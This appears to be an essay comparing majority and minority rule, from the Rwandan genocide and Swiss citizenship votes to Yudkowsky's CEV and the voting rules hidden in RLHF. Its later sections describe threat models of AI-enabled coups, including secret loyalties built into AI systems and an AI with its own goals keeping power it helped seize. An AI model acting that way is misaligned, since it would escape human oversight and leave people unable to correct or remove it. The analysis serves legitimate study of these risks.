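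The settler colonies are better evidence against denying people the vote than against majority rule. Where native people still outnumbered the settlers, the settlers' government was minority rule, as in apartheid South Africa. Where the settlers had become the majority, the vote might not have saved native people, because the settlers could have outvoted them. If Mann is right about the colonies, an unelected official with nothing to gain from the land may sometimes protect people better than local voters who want it.

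Mann treats Nazi Germany as a partial exception to his claim about authoritarian governments, because it was a highly authoritarian state that grew out of a failing democracy and mobilised the majority against a minority. It was still minority rule, since Hitler had abolished free elections. More generally, Mann finds that murderous cleansing requires radical leaders, violent militias and many supporters. These supporters are not normally a majority, so killing in the name of the majority does not prove that most people wanted it.

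### Burundi and Rwanda

Burundi and Rwanda allow a closer comparison between rulers from an ethnic majority and rulers from a minority. In both countries, Hutu made up roughly 85 per cent of the population and Tutsi most of the rest. For most of the three decades after both became independent in 1962, Tutsi dominated Burundi's government and army, while Hutu ruled Rwanda.

In April 1972, Hutu rebels killed Tutsi in southern Burundi. The army and allied youth groups responded by killing Hutu throughout the country for several months, mainly targeting officials, teachers, students and other educated people. Estimates of the death toll commonly range from 100,000 to 300,000. Harff gives a figure of 140,000 for the longer period from 1965 to 1973. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days.

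On these estimates, Rwanda's Hutu-led state killed about two to ten times as many people as Burundi's Tutsi-led state, even though there were far fewer Tutsi than Hutu. The difference is even greater as a share of each group. The killers in Rwanda probably murdered most of the country's Tutsi, while those in Burundi killed at most about one in ten Hutu.

One possible reason is that Burundi's rulers needed the Hutu, who grew most of the country's food. They could protect their power by killing anyone who might lead a revolt. Rwanda's extremists, who called the Tutsi vermin, wanted to eradicate them. A small minority is also easier to wipe out than a large majority, and rulers who belong to the majority can recruit more of the victims' neighbours as killers.

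But two cases can't establish this. Rwanda's government was also fighting a Tutsi-led rebel army, and extremists within it opposed a peace agreement that required them to share power. Nor did Hutu rule always lead to killing on this scale. Harff lists between 12,000 and 20,000 deaths in Rwanda in 1963 and 1964, far fewer than in Burundi in 1972. *On the Path to Genocide* describes decades of relative peace and some cooperation between Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda before 1994. The Hutu were the majority throughout, so the size of the two groups can't explain why the genocide happened when it did.

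The two cases are also not evidence about majority voting, because neither country was a democracy. Burundi's president, Michel Micombero, had seized power in a coup in 1966, and Rwanda's Juvénal Habyarimana had done the same in 1973. Rwanda had several parties by 1994, but Williams classes it as an autocracy because Habyarimana's party dominated political life. After unknown attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane that April, hardliners took control and murdered moderate politicians, many of them Hutu. Neither ordinary Hutu nor Tutsi could vote the killers out. Rwanda, one of Mann's main cases, does fit his description of a weakening dictatorship in which rival factions compete for power.

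Each country's violence also frightened people in the other. Tutsi in Burundi had seen Hutu drive many Tutsi out of Rwanda around 1960, and Hutu in Rwanda learned from the killings of 1972 how dangerous a Tutsi government could be. In June 1993, Burundi held its first free presidential election and chose a Hutu, Melchior Ndadaye. Tutsi soldiers murdered him that October, and 50,000 people died over the following months, according to Harff's list. A group that expects its opponents to kill it once they are in power has little reason to accept losing an election.

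## How minorities fare when the public votes

In working democracies, majorities do far less harm than the killers in Burundi and Rwanda did, and researchers can measure that harm more exactly. They mostly compare what voters decide directly with what elected politicians decide. Both are forms of majority rule, so the results can suggest which is safer for minorities, but not whether a ruling minority would treat them better or worse.

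### Swiss votes on citizenship

The best evidence comes from Switzerland, where townspeople used to vote on which of their foreign neighbours could become citizens. Applicants first had to live in the country for at least 12 years, pass background checks and attend an interview about their language skills, finances and integration. In the early 1990s, citizens decided in about 79 per cent of municipalities, usually by a show of hands at an assembly, and an elected council decided in most of the rest.

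A few Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on citizenship applications and sent voters a leaflet describing each applicant. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, compared the leaflets with the results and found that country of origin mattered more than anything else about an applicant. The share of "no" votes was about 40 per cent higher for people from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar people from northern and western Europe. So if 40 per cent of voters would have rejected a German applicant, about 56 per cent would have rejected a similar Turkish applicant, enough to defeat the application. Language skills and integration made almost no difference. Yet Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and citizenship in Switzerland* (2013) reports a 2008 poll in which 88 per cent of Swiss voters opposed discrimination by country of origin in these decisions.

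In July 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship applications were unconstitutional. Applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever rejected them had to give a reason, and voters in a secret ballot give none. Municipal assemblies tried to comply by treating doubts raised at the meeting as the reason for a rejection. In 2004 the court said it would tolerate this only temporarily. Several cantons then passed laws that moved the decision to elected councils, and about 600 municipalities had to switch.

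In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019) followed 1,360 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. They compared each town that switched with its own past, after allowing for changes that affected the whole country. Courts and cantons imposed the switch, so it worked much like an experiment. If the towns had chosen it themselves, a rise in new citizens might only have shown that they were becoming friendlier to foreigners.

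Under popular votes, about 2 per cent of eligible foreigners became citizens each year. The switch to councils raised this rate by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60 per cent, though the true increase could probably be anywhere between 44 and 79 per cent. Hainmueller and Hangartner estimate that about 12,000 fewer people would have become citizens over five years without the switch.

These figures count new citizens per eligible foreigner, not approvals per application, so part of the rise could have come from more people applying. More applications can't explain the initial jump, because applications took three to five years to reach a vote, and the people whose cases the councils decided first had applied before anyone knew about the change. They may explain some of the later growth, since the rate more than doubled within three years.

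Two checks make other explanations less likely. The towns that switched had shown no unusual trend in the five years beforehand. Naturalization also did not rise among foreigners who had been married to a Swiss citizen for at least five years and used a separate procedure, in which a federal office decides instead of the town.

### Why elected councils approved more people

The voters had elected the councillors, who presumably shared many of their prejudices. Where the Swiss People's Party, the country's main anti-immigration party, did well in federal elections, it also tended to hold more council seats. But a councillor who wanted to reject somebody had to give a public reason, and a court could overturn the decision. Swiss law allowed rejection for poor language skills but not for origin or religion.

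Of the officials who ran the town offices, 37 suggested reasons for the rise, and 25 of them said that the duty to justify a rejection played a major role. One said that politicians "cannot vote against Yugoslavian applicants on principle".

Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained the most from the switch, while southern Europeans gained little or nothing. The change made a large difference where the Swiss People's Party was strong and hardly any where it was weak. Hainmueller and Hangartner argue that if councillors were just more tolerant than voters, the rise should have been similar everywhere. This argument is not fully convincing, because tolerant councillors can do little for applicants whom voters would have accepted anyway.

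The evidence from appeals is better. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, councils that faced many successful appeals in one year naturalised about 40 per cent more people in the next. Unsuccessful appeals had no such effect, so the councillors were probably not just avoiding paperwork. Appeals showed no effect on the results of popular votes, but that test covered only 35 municipalities and could easily have missed a modest effect.

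Attendance at assemblies is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise. Assemblies may have attracted the residents with the strongest feelings about foreigners, but the rise was about 72 per cent in towns that had used assemblies and 80 per cent in towns that had used secret ballots.

Hainmueller and Hangartner suspect that popular votes on whole groups would be harsher still, because people tend to judge an individual more kindly than the group she belongs to. Surveys also show less hostility to immigrants in Switzerland than in most of the other countries they cover. The protection that councils gave may not extend to lawmaking. A council deciding on one applicant applies existing law, and a court can check whether it did so properly, but legislators can change the law itself. As the economist John Matsusaka has pointed out, legislatures passed almost all segregation laws in the American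 South, and the courts upheld them for decades.

In June 2008 nearly 64 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a Swiss People's Party proposal to let municipalities hold final popular votes on citizenship again. Some may have voted against citizenship for Turkish neighbours in the past and still preferred a rule that would stop them from doing so again. Others probably lived in towns where such votes had never been a problem.

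### American ballot measures

About half of American states let citizens put proposed laws to a popular vote. Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, examined more than three decades of votes on civil rights and argued that such votes encourage majority tyranny because they bypass the filters of representative government. Voters approved more than three quarters of the measures restricting civil rights, but only about a third of initiatives and popular referendums in general.

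The political scientists Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler questioned Gamble's sample in 1998. They argued that voters are more likely to approve such measures in small communities than in whole states, as Madison's case for a large republic would suggest. The Williams Institute (2009), a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, updated part of Gamble's work by listing 120 measures on discrimination against gay, bisexual and transgender people between 1974 and 2009, excluding votes on marriage. All but 28 were local, so a count that gives a town the same weight as a state mostly describes towns. That is a fair criticism of a national average, but gay people in those towns still have to live with the results.

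Of the 120 measures, 115 aimed to remove or block protections or to require discrimination. The political scientists Dyck and Lascher found a similar imbalance in California, where 15 initiatives between 1946 and 2016 aimed to restrict minority rights and only one aimed to expand civil rights. One reason may be that minorities tend to win their rights through courts and legislatures, and opponents then use the ballot to repeal them. Donovan (2013) describes this backlash in *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities*.

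Donovan also thinks that ballot campaigns stir up prejudice more than ordinary elections do. Voters can judge candidates by their parties and records, but in a vote on gay marriage they are more likely to rely on what they think of gay people. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* found that religious people in states that voted on same-sex marriage felt less warmly towards gays and lesbians after the campaign. A minority could therefore win such a vote and still be worse off in daily life.

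### Who wins in California

Civil rights measures are a small part of what Americans vote on, and a minority may do well on taxes, schools or the environment. Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, used exit polls on 51 Californian ballot measures between 1978 and 2000 to estimate how often voters in each group won. White voters had a 62 per cent chance of being on the winning side, compared with 59 or 60 per cent for black, Latino and Asian American voters. On the issues minority voters considered most important, such as education, crime and jobs, the chance was 52 per cent for Latinos and about 59 per cent for everyone else.

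A majority vote always puts more than half of the voters on the winning side, so winning more than half the time is weak evidence that a group fares well. The small gap between the groups in how often they win is better evidence. White people cast about 68 per cent of the votes by 2000 and could have outvoted everybody else each time, but they seldom voted together, and on a typical measure only 61 per cent of them agreed.

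The gap was much wider on measures aimed at minorities. Hajnal and colleagues found eight such measures among 128 initiatives and referendums since 1970, and had polling data on six. The table shows the percentage of each group that supported those six, all of which passed.

| Year | Aim of the measure | White | Black | Latino | Asian American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | End busing to integrate schools | 62 | 46 | 39 | No data |
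| 1984 | Call for ballots in English only | 74 | 35 | 52 | No data |
| 1986 | Make English the official language | 71 | 60 | 38 | 45 |
| 1994 | Deny most public services to illegal immigrants | 63 | 47 | 23 | 47 |
| 1996 | End state affirmative action | 59 | 26 | 24 | 39 |
| 1998 | End most bilingual education | 67 | 48 | 37 | 57 |

On average, 66 per cent of white voters were on the winning side, compared with about 44 per cent of black voters and 36 per cent of Latinos. Yet Hajnal and colleagues estimated a black voter's chance of winning on such measures at 64 per cent and a Latino's at 40 per cent, and concluded that only Latinos had much to worry about. Their estimates are for a hypothetical man with moderate views who belongs to neither main party. Most black Californians were Democrats, so adjusting for party and ideology removes much of the disagreement between black and white voters.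 Without that adjustment, the results are less reassuring: most black voters lost on five of the six measures, though two of those results were close.

Counting victories also ignores how much each vote matters to the people affected. A Latino family could lose more from the 1994 measure than it gained from winning ten votes about bonds and parks. Illegal immigrants, who stood to lose the most, could not vote. The courts eventually overturned the measure, so some of the protection again came from judges.

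### Referendums in other countries

Bochsler and Hug (2015), in *How minorities fare under referendums*, argue that popular votes are not inherently biased against minorities. They expect referendums and initiatives to move policy towards what voters want, which may be more or less generous than what politicians want. Suppose a government wants to fund ten schools for a minority and most voters would fund six. If opponents can force a referendum, the government has a reason to propose something closer to six. If it wants to fund only two, and citizens can propose laws themselves, it has a reason to fund more.

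Public votes have both restricted and expanded the rights of minorities. In 2009, 57.5 per cent of Swiss voters banned the building of new minarets, against the advice of the government and parliament. In Florida in 2018, almost 65 per cent of voters restored the vote to most people who had completed sentences for serious crimes, a group in which black people were heavily over-represented. The following year the state legislature narrowed the reform by requiring people in this group to pay their fines and court fees before they could vote.

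It is hard to say which kind of result is more common. Stefanini notes that referendums outside Switzerland and the United States are too rare for a good statistical comparison of their effects on fundamental rights. Silagadze's *Referendums and minorities* calls the existing findings inconclusive.

Better-educated voters may not reliably protect minorities either. *Who supports minority rights in popular votes?* (Vatter, Stadelmann-Steffen and Danaci, 2014) analysed 39 Swiss votes between 1981 and 2009. Education made a large difference in votes on extending the rights of little-known cultural minorities, but none in votes on taking existing rights away.

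Popular votes are particularly risky in a country where two large groups take opposite sides. In 1950 Belgium held a referendum on whether King Leopold III, whom many Belgians blamed for his conduct during the German occupation, should return to the throne. About 58 per cent voted for his return, with most Dutch speakers in favour and most French speakers against. When he came back, strikes and riots broke out in the French-speaking south, and he gave up his powers within weeks. Belgium has not held a national referendum since.

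Groups that are likely to lose referendums do not always dislike them. *Do I want it if we'll lose it?* (Niessen, Mueller and Reuchamps, 2025) studied national minorities in federal states and found that group membership had some influence on which kinds of democracy people wanted, but that their political ideology, economic situation and satisfaction with the existing system mattered at least as much. Hajnal and colleagues cite a 1997 California poll in which 73 per cent of both white people and Latinos called ballot measures a good thing for the state, although Latinos had lost badly on two such measures in the previous three years. Fewer Black Californians, 57 per cent, said the same.

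## Whose values a very powerful AI should carry out

People who lose under majority rule can hope that a court or later voters will reverse the result. A federal court struck down the core of California's 1994 measure on public services, and in 2016 the state's voters undid most of the 1998 measure against bilingual education. People who live under a dictator can hope that he dies or that his guards desert him. An AI powerful enough to act on one set of values everywhere, and to stop anyone from changing them, could take away all of these hopes. Nobody has built such a system, but people who expect one have had to ask again whether to fear the majority or a minority more, knowing that a mistake might be permanent.

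Before anyone can vote, whoever builds the AI must also decide whose wishes it considers and how it combines them, because a vote can't settle who takes part in it. The politicians who united South Africa in 1909 also had to decide whose wishes would count, and they counted mostly those of white men.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known answer, usually called CEV. He proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought longer.

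In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who knows this and wants to help Fred will try to get him box B. CEV extends this reasoning to moral questions and to everyone alive. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where these predicted wishes agree.

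To judge agreement, the AI would consider how strong and clear people's wishes are rather than take a majority vote, so a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. A muddled preference contradicts itself, like that of a man who will complain whether or not he gets a banana. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky wrote that if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying what we have.

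An AI that could predict people this well would not have to take their word for how much they cared, so they could gain nothing by exaggerating. That would remove the main obstacle Dahl saw to weighing intensity, but the AI would still need a way to compare the strength of one person's wish with another's.

The programmers would get no extra weight. Yudkowsky reached this rule by asking what he would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do if they were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a moral mistake. He would want them to consult all of humanity, and they would want the same of him. He also disliked the idea of giving wiser people more weight, because the programmers would then have to define wisdom.

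### Yudkowsky's reservations

Yudkowsky began revising the scheme within two days of writing it. He realised that a system that requires compromise on everything is almost impossible to change, because people would have to reach a compromise on how to remove that requirement. He stopped treating the rules about agreement as fixed parts of the initial design, and thought a strong enough consensus might need the power to replace the whole design. This reduces vetoes' bias towards the status quo, but also weakens the protection they give a minority.

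Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the proposal, describes CEV as much too difficult for a first attempt at a very powerful AI. It recommends starting with one that carries out limited tasks and leaving CEV for a second AI.

A note of 2023 on the same page, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, concedes a more alarming problem. Some versions of the idea have people bargain over the future through delegates, as in a parliament, and give everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rewards the worst people. Suppose there are 100 people, and 99 of them would rule in a way worth one unit to each of the others. The last would create a hell for everyone but herself, worth −100 units to each of them. If the bargaining fails, each of the 99 can expect

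0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The 99 would do better to let her use all the world's resources as she likes, as long as she does not create the hell, since that is worse than nothing. One per cent of the people would then rule the rest by threatening them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject such a starting point. He added that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, should not be trusted to build CEV.

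### How much agreement is enough

Even without threats, somebody has to decide how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. The AI can't get the answer from CEV, because it needs the answer before it can work out what people agree on. If a little opposition is enough to stop the AI, a few people who think death is good for us could keep everyone from getting a cure for ageing. If the AI needs very little agreement to act, 99 per cent of people could have it kill the other one per cent.

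Yudkowsky gave no formula, but an invented one shows how hard it is to avoid both dangers. Suppose that in a community of 100, each wish has a strength from one to five, and a muddled wish counts for half its strength. The AI adds up the strengths for and against an action, and acts only if support is at least a certain multiple of opposition.

| Proposal | Support | Opposition | Multiple of 3 | Multiple of 20 |
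|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people have a weak, muddled wish for a fence and ten strongly object | 30 | 50 | Fails | Fails |
| The same ten strongly want to remove a wall and the 60 have a weak, muddled objection | 50 | 30 | Fails | Fails |
| 95 people strongly want a cure for ageing and five strongly object | 475 | 25 | Passes | Fails |
| 99 people weakly want to kill the last one | 99 | 5 | Passes | Fails |

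The ten can stop the fence but can't remove the wall, as Yudkowsky intended. But no multiple gives the right answer on both the cure and the killing, because it has to be above 19.8 to save the victim and at most 19 to allow the cure.

Allowing a wider range of preference strengths would help. If a wish to stay alive can count for 100, and support must be three times the opposition, the killing needs 300 units of support and has only 99. The cure has 9,500 units and passes even if each of its five opponents also counts for 100. But if the 99 hate their victim with a strength of four each, their support rises to 396 and the killing passes, a weakness that quadratic voting shares.

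It is also not always safe for the AI to do nothing. If people disagree about whether to protect an unpopular group, an AI that waits for them to agree leaves the group unprotected from neighbours who might harm it.

The cure would be less of a problem if people could choose whether to take it. Yudkowsky considered going further and letting the AI serve each person's wishes separately, which would avoid what he called a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He rejected this as a starting point because a collective system could later decide to give everyone separate control, but a system of separate individuals would have no way to change the rules between them. He also worried that an AI that followed only a baby's wishes might never let her grow into an adult, because a baby has no wish to become one.

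### Whether reflection would make people kinder

CEV's main protection against a cruel majority is the hope that people would not be cruel if they thought about it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would leave the killing out of Fred's wishes because the man he wants to be would be horrified by it.

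Yudkowsky also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out when the AI adds up people's wishes, whereas goodwill accumulates. Israelis' hatred of Palestinians and Palestinians' hatred of Israelis would offset each other, but Gandhi's goodwill toward everybody would add to other people's. This argument is reassuring only when the hatreds are about equally strong. If 99 people hate one person, that person's hatred of them cancels very little of theirs.

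A harder case is someone who wants to force his neighbours to convert because he believes it will save them from hell. He may not hate them, and if his belief survives reflection, more thought may only make him more determined. Critics suspect that people who expect everyone to become tolerant really expect everyone to come to agree with them. They argue that anyone certain that people would become tolerant could program the AI to be tolerant instead of relying on a prediction. A supporter can reply that she is confident people would become more tolerant but unsure that her own definition of tolerance is right, which is a good reason not to make it permanent.

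Yudkowsky did not claim to know that CEV would turn out well, and he called it "a real possibility" that 80 per cent of humanity would vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design, partly because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world.

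Yudkowsky would instead let the programmers stop the AI but not steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. The judge would have a veto over everyone else's future, and it is hard to know how anyone could use it well. He pointed out that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

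The Arbital page describes a more elaborate check for the case where 90 per cent of people are selfish enough to want artificial people as slaves. The AI would work out everyone's CEV, then predict whether the people who had contributed to the project would, on reflection, find the result too horrible to allow. If so, it would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to disregard everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI would shut down. The contributors could protect the artificial people from slavery without being able to dictate a future of their own. But this would still give a minority a veto because they had helped to build the AI.

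### Who counts

The slaves need the contributors' help because CEV does not count artificial people. It counts living humans, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, and leaves out animals, the dead and people not yet born. Arbital defends this as a simple boundary that most people could accept without fighting. It argues that if it is right to care about animals or the dead, people's extrapolated wishes will include that care.

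An unsigned comment on the page disputes that the boundary is so natural. A rich woman might propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might want to include future generations. Counting everyone alive equally would also take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it is a strange way to keep them from fighting. That is a good objection to the claim that equality keeps the peace, but a weaker one to equality itself, since giving people enough influence to stop them fighting rewards whoever can do the most damage.

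Future people make it especially hard to decide whose values to count. Yudkowsky thought that trillions of people or more might live in the future. If so, even a unanimous decision by everyone now alive would be minority rule if it still bound those people once they were born. CEV partly allows for this because it tries to predict how people's values will develop and leaves room for later changes.

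Animals can't expect even that much, because they would depend on people's sympathy. Arbital suggests that a small number of people who strongly oppose cruelty to animals would probably be enough to prevent it, since a superintelligence could give everyone else what they wanted without hurting animals. But suppose an AI counted only the values of men, or only those of the head of the company that built it. Women might do well if those people cared about them enough, but few women would accept the arrangement. Animals are at greater risk, because people already kill tens of billions of them a year for food. The same objection applies to any digital minds that turn out to be able to suffer. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, a selfish majority votes to let people create conscious beings on their computers and torture them, because the rule harms hardly any of the voters.

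Including animals could cause other problems. Arbital warns that nobody knows what an animal would want if it could think for a thousand years, and that people might regret giving it a vote. One compromise is to protect animals from suffering without trying to predict their opinions, as the law already does for babies.

### Rulers who need nobody

CEV also assumes that the people who control the AI are willing to share it. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered what might happen if those people are unwilling. *The coup that arrived early*, a critical reading of their report, lists the dangers they saw. The head of a government or company could command a workforce of AI systems loyal only to him. Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people rely on. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves.

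The old limits on minority rule mostly come from the ruler's need for other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, clerks can lose the orders, and workers can strike. If AI could do all of these jobs, the lone commander of the 99 would have no guards whose consciences could stop him. Acton's reserve of power in the masses would do little against an army of machines. The leader who had to share her 1,200 coins with ten supporters could keep them all if she needed no supporters. She would also lose her encompassing interest in the people's prosperity if machines produced her income. Her subjects would be in the position of the Cherokee, whose work the settlers did not need.

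Davidson made a similar point about democracy in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He argued that until now a country has needed healthy citizens with some power of their own to compete with other countries, but that with advanced AI it may not. The essay *Extreme power concentration* adds that the resulting states could be more stable than any earlier dictatorship, even if the AI always did what its operators wanted. A dictator's death has often given his subjects a chance for change, but machines could go on enforcing his orders after he died.

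AI would make an oppressive majority more dangerous too. In Tocqueville's Baltimore example, the militia ignored an order to protect the editors. Obedient machines might have saved them, but could also carry out a majority's order to expel the 40 when human police would have refused.

### Objections and recent evidence

The argument depends on how much human work AI can replace. As long as people still run the power stations and repair the machines, they can refuse to cooperate. A ruler might need to automate nearly everything before he was safe from a strike, and his opponents might notice before he finished. Rival companies and governments may also have AI of similar strength, in which case nobody could easily take over.

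The ruler might not stay in control either. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI, and can't easily have people supervise it at the same time. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power for itself. This risk shouldn't reassure everyone else, though it might deter a cautious plotter.

*The coup that arrived early* criticises the report on different grounds. It argues that events have already overtaken part of the report's account, and that the institutions meant to prevent seizures of power may be helping to cause them. Hadshar herself now puts more weight on slower changes. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she said that a small elite could gain effective control of the world's political and economic decisions without a coup. Inequality could grow as AI replaced workers, while citizens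 lost the ability to understand what was happening. There might be no single day when the public could see that it had lost power.

A dispute in early 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which side is the threat. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the American Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department tried to make it give way. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning of how such risks will develop. It is fair to describe the company both as a check on a government that wanted dangerous powers and as a handful of unelected people overruling an elected government. Since nobody had voted for the company, the case for it rests on what it refused to do.

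AI developers have acknowledged the danger. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models compares them to the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has stopped earlier seizures of power, and tells them to refuse to help with such seizures too, even if Anthropic asks. If the models reliably followed this rule, rulers would again need cooperation that could be refused. But Anthropic could remove the rule, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had.

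### Designs for a lasting choice

Several designs try to protect people from both dangers. CEV counts everybody alive, which at least makes it harder for a small group to choose a future for itself. Its weakness is that the people building the AI may expect humanity to agree on very little, and may prefer to use only their own values. They may believe they would treat everyone well, and perhaps they would, but everyone else would depend on the good character of rulers they could not remove, as the subjects of Plato's wise king would.

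Keeping early decisions reversible would also help. Yudkowsky wanted the starting design to avoid steps that nobody could take back. One way to do this would be to give an AI authority that lapses after ten years unless people vote to renew it. If renewal needed 67 votes out of 100, any 34 people could end the arrangement. That would protect them from an AI that oppressed them, but it would also let them threaten to switch off one that was keeping everybody alive. The plan also works only if the AI gives up its authority when its term ends.

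Control can also be divided. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a president could not use it against a court or parliament that had nothing comparable. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties and requiring several independent authorisations before a military AI takes extreme action. It also warns that spreading powerful AI widely is risky. If each of 100 people has an AI that can design a deadly virus, any one of them could endanger everyone. Requiring three of five officials to approve each use of a single system avoids this risk, because none of them can act alone.

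None of these designs protects a person nearly everyone is willing to harm. To do that, the AI would have to guarantee everyone a minimum, such as survival and freedom from torture, whatever the majority or the AI's owners wanted. Yudkowsky's doubts about listing rights are a reason to keep the list short and to let a very large majority change it. They are a weaker reason to have no list, because people could later repeal a mistaken right but couldn't undo deaths that a missing right would have prevented. He himself guessed that whatever replaced the starting design would include a bill of rights.

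Such a guarantee might forbid only the AI itself from killing or torturing anyone, which would leave people free to kill and torture each other. If the AI also had to stop them, it would protect far more people, but it would have to watch nearly everyone.

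## How preference training weighs majorities and minorities

Nobody has built the machine that CEV describes, but AI companies already combine many people's wishes whenever they train a chatbot. The usual method is preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps:

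1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The company collects thousands of these choices from many people and pools them.
2. The company fits a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score. The scores have to predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
3. The company trains the chatbot to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

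Nobody announces a voting rule at any point, but the second step contains one. Most companies turn scores into predictions with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted share of choices that go to A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose 60 raters out of 100 prefer A and 40 prefer B. The best fit gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's. It would give the same scores if all 100 raters had identical tastes and each picked A 60 per cent of the time, because the formula treats disagreement between people as one person's indecision. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) write in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the training serves a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices.

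The third step can then turn a modest majority's preference into the answer the chatbot almost always gives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of this step, in which one number sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot starts out giving A and B equally often and that number is 1, it ends up giving A 60 per cent of the time. At 5 the share rises to 88 per cent, and at 10 to 98 per cent, so the 40 raters who prefer B might almost never see it.

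### The hidden Borda count

The majority's favourite gets the higher score when there are only two answers, but it may not get the highest when there are three or more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the standard fit ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer.

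Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns two points, a second place one, and a third place none, A gets 120 points (60 × 2), B gets 140 (60 × 1 + 40 × 2), and C gets 40. B wins, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to both alternatives.

The reward model reaches the same result because no set of scores can match all three comparisons. The table shows the scores that fit best when raters compare each pair equally often.

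| Comparison | Share of raters who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The scores predict the wrong win rate for every comparison but the right average win rate for each answer. In both columns, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. The best fit always matches the actual averages, and an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average. Ranking answers by score is therefore the same as ranking them by how often they win, which is what Borda points measure.

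If the company leaves out C, which all 100 people like less than B, A beats B by 60 to 40. Whoever chooses the answers for comparison can therefore change the winner, just as the person who set the order of the votes could in the pasture example. Under Halpern and colleagues' version of the Borda score, B wins in this example whenever C and close copies of it make up more than a fifth of the answers. Chatbots often produce many slightly reworded versions of the same answer, so C's share could pass a fifth by accident. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to crowded groups of similar answers, but somebody has to decide which answers count as similar.

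B is not obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and his co-authors use a similar example, with five people choosing a colour, and call the result counterintuitive because three of the five put the losing colour first. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. This gives a minority some protection, though critics complain it also rewards blandness.

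Many companies switch to a different rule when they clean the data. If several raters judge the same pair, the company may record only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. The fit then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first, and the 60 win instead of the 40.

### Lying raters and imperfect scores

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 pretend to like B least and rank the answers A, C, B, the totals become 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B, so A wins. If the 40 expect this, they can rank the answers C, B, A. C then wins with 140 points, although all 100 people really prefer B to C. Hired raters who never meet are unlikely to coordinate like this, but organised users who send feedback on a public chatbot might.

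Actual reward models do not follow the Borda count exactly. The proof assumes unlimited data and lets each answer take any score. A working reward model has to score answers nobody has rated, so it relies on features that answers share, and changing one answer's score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, a result that neither a majority nor a minority wanted.

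### How far training departs from total welfare

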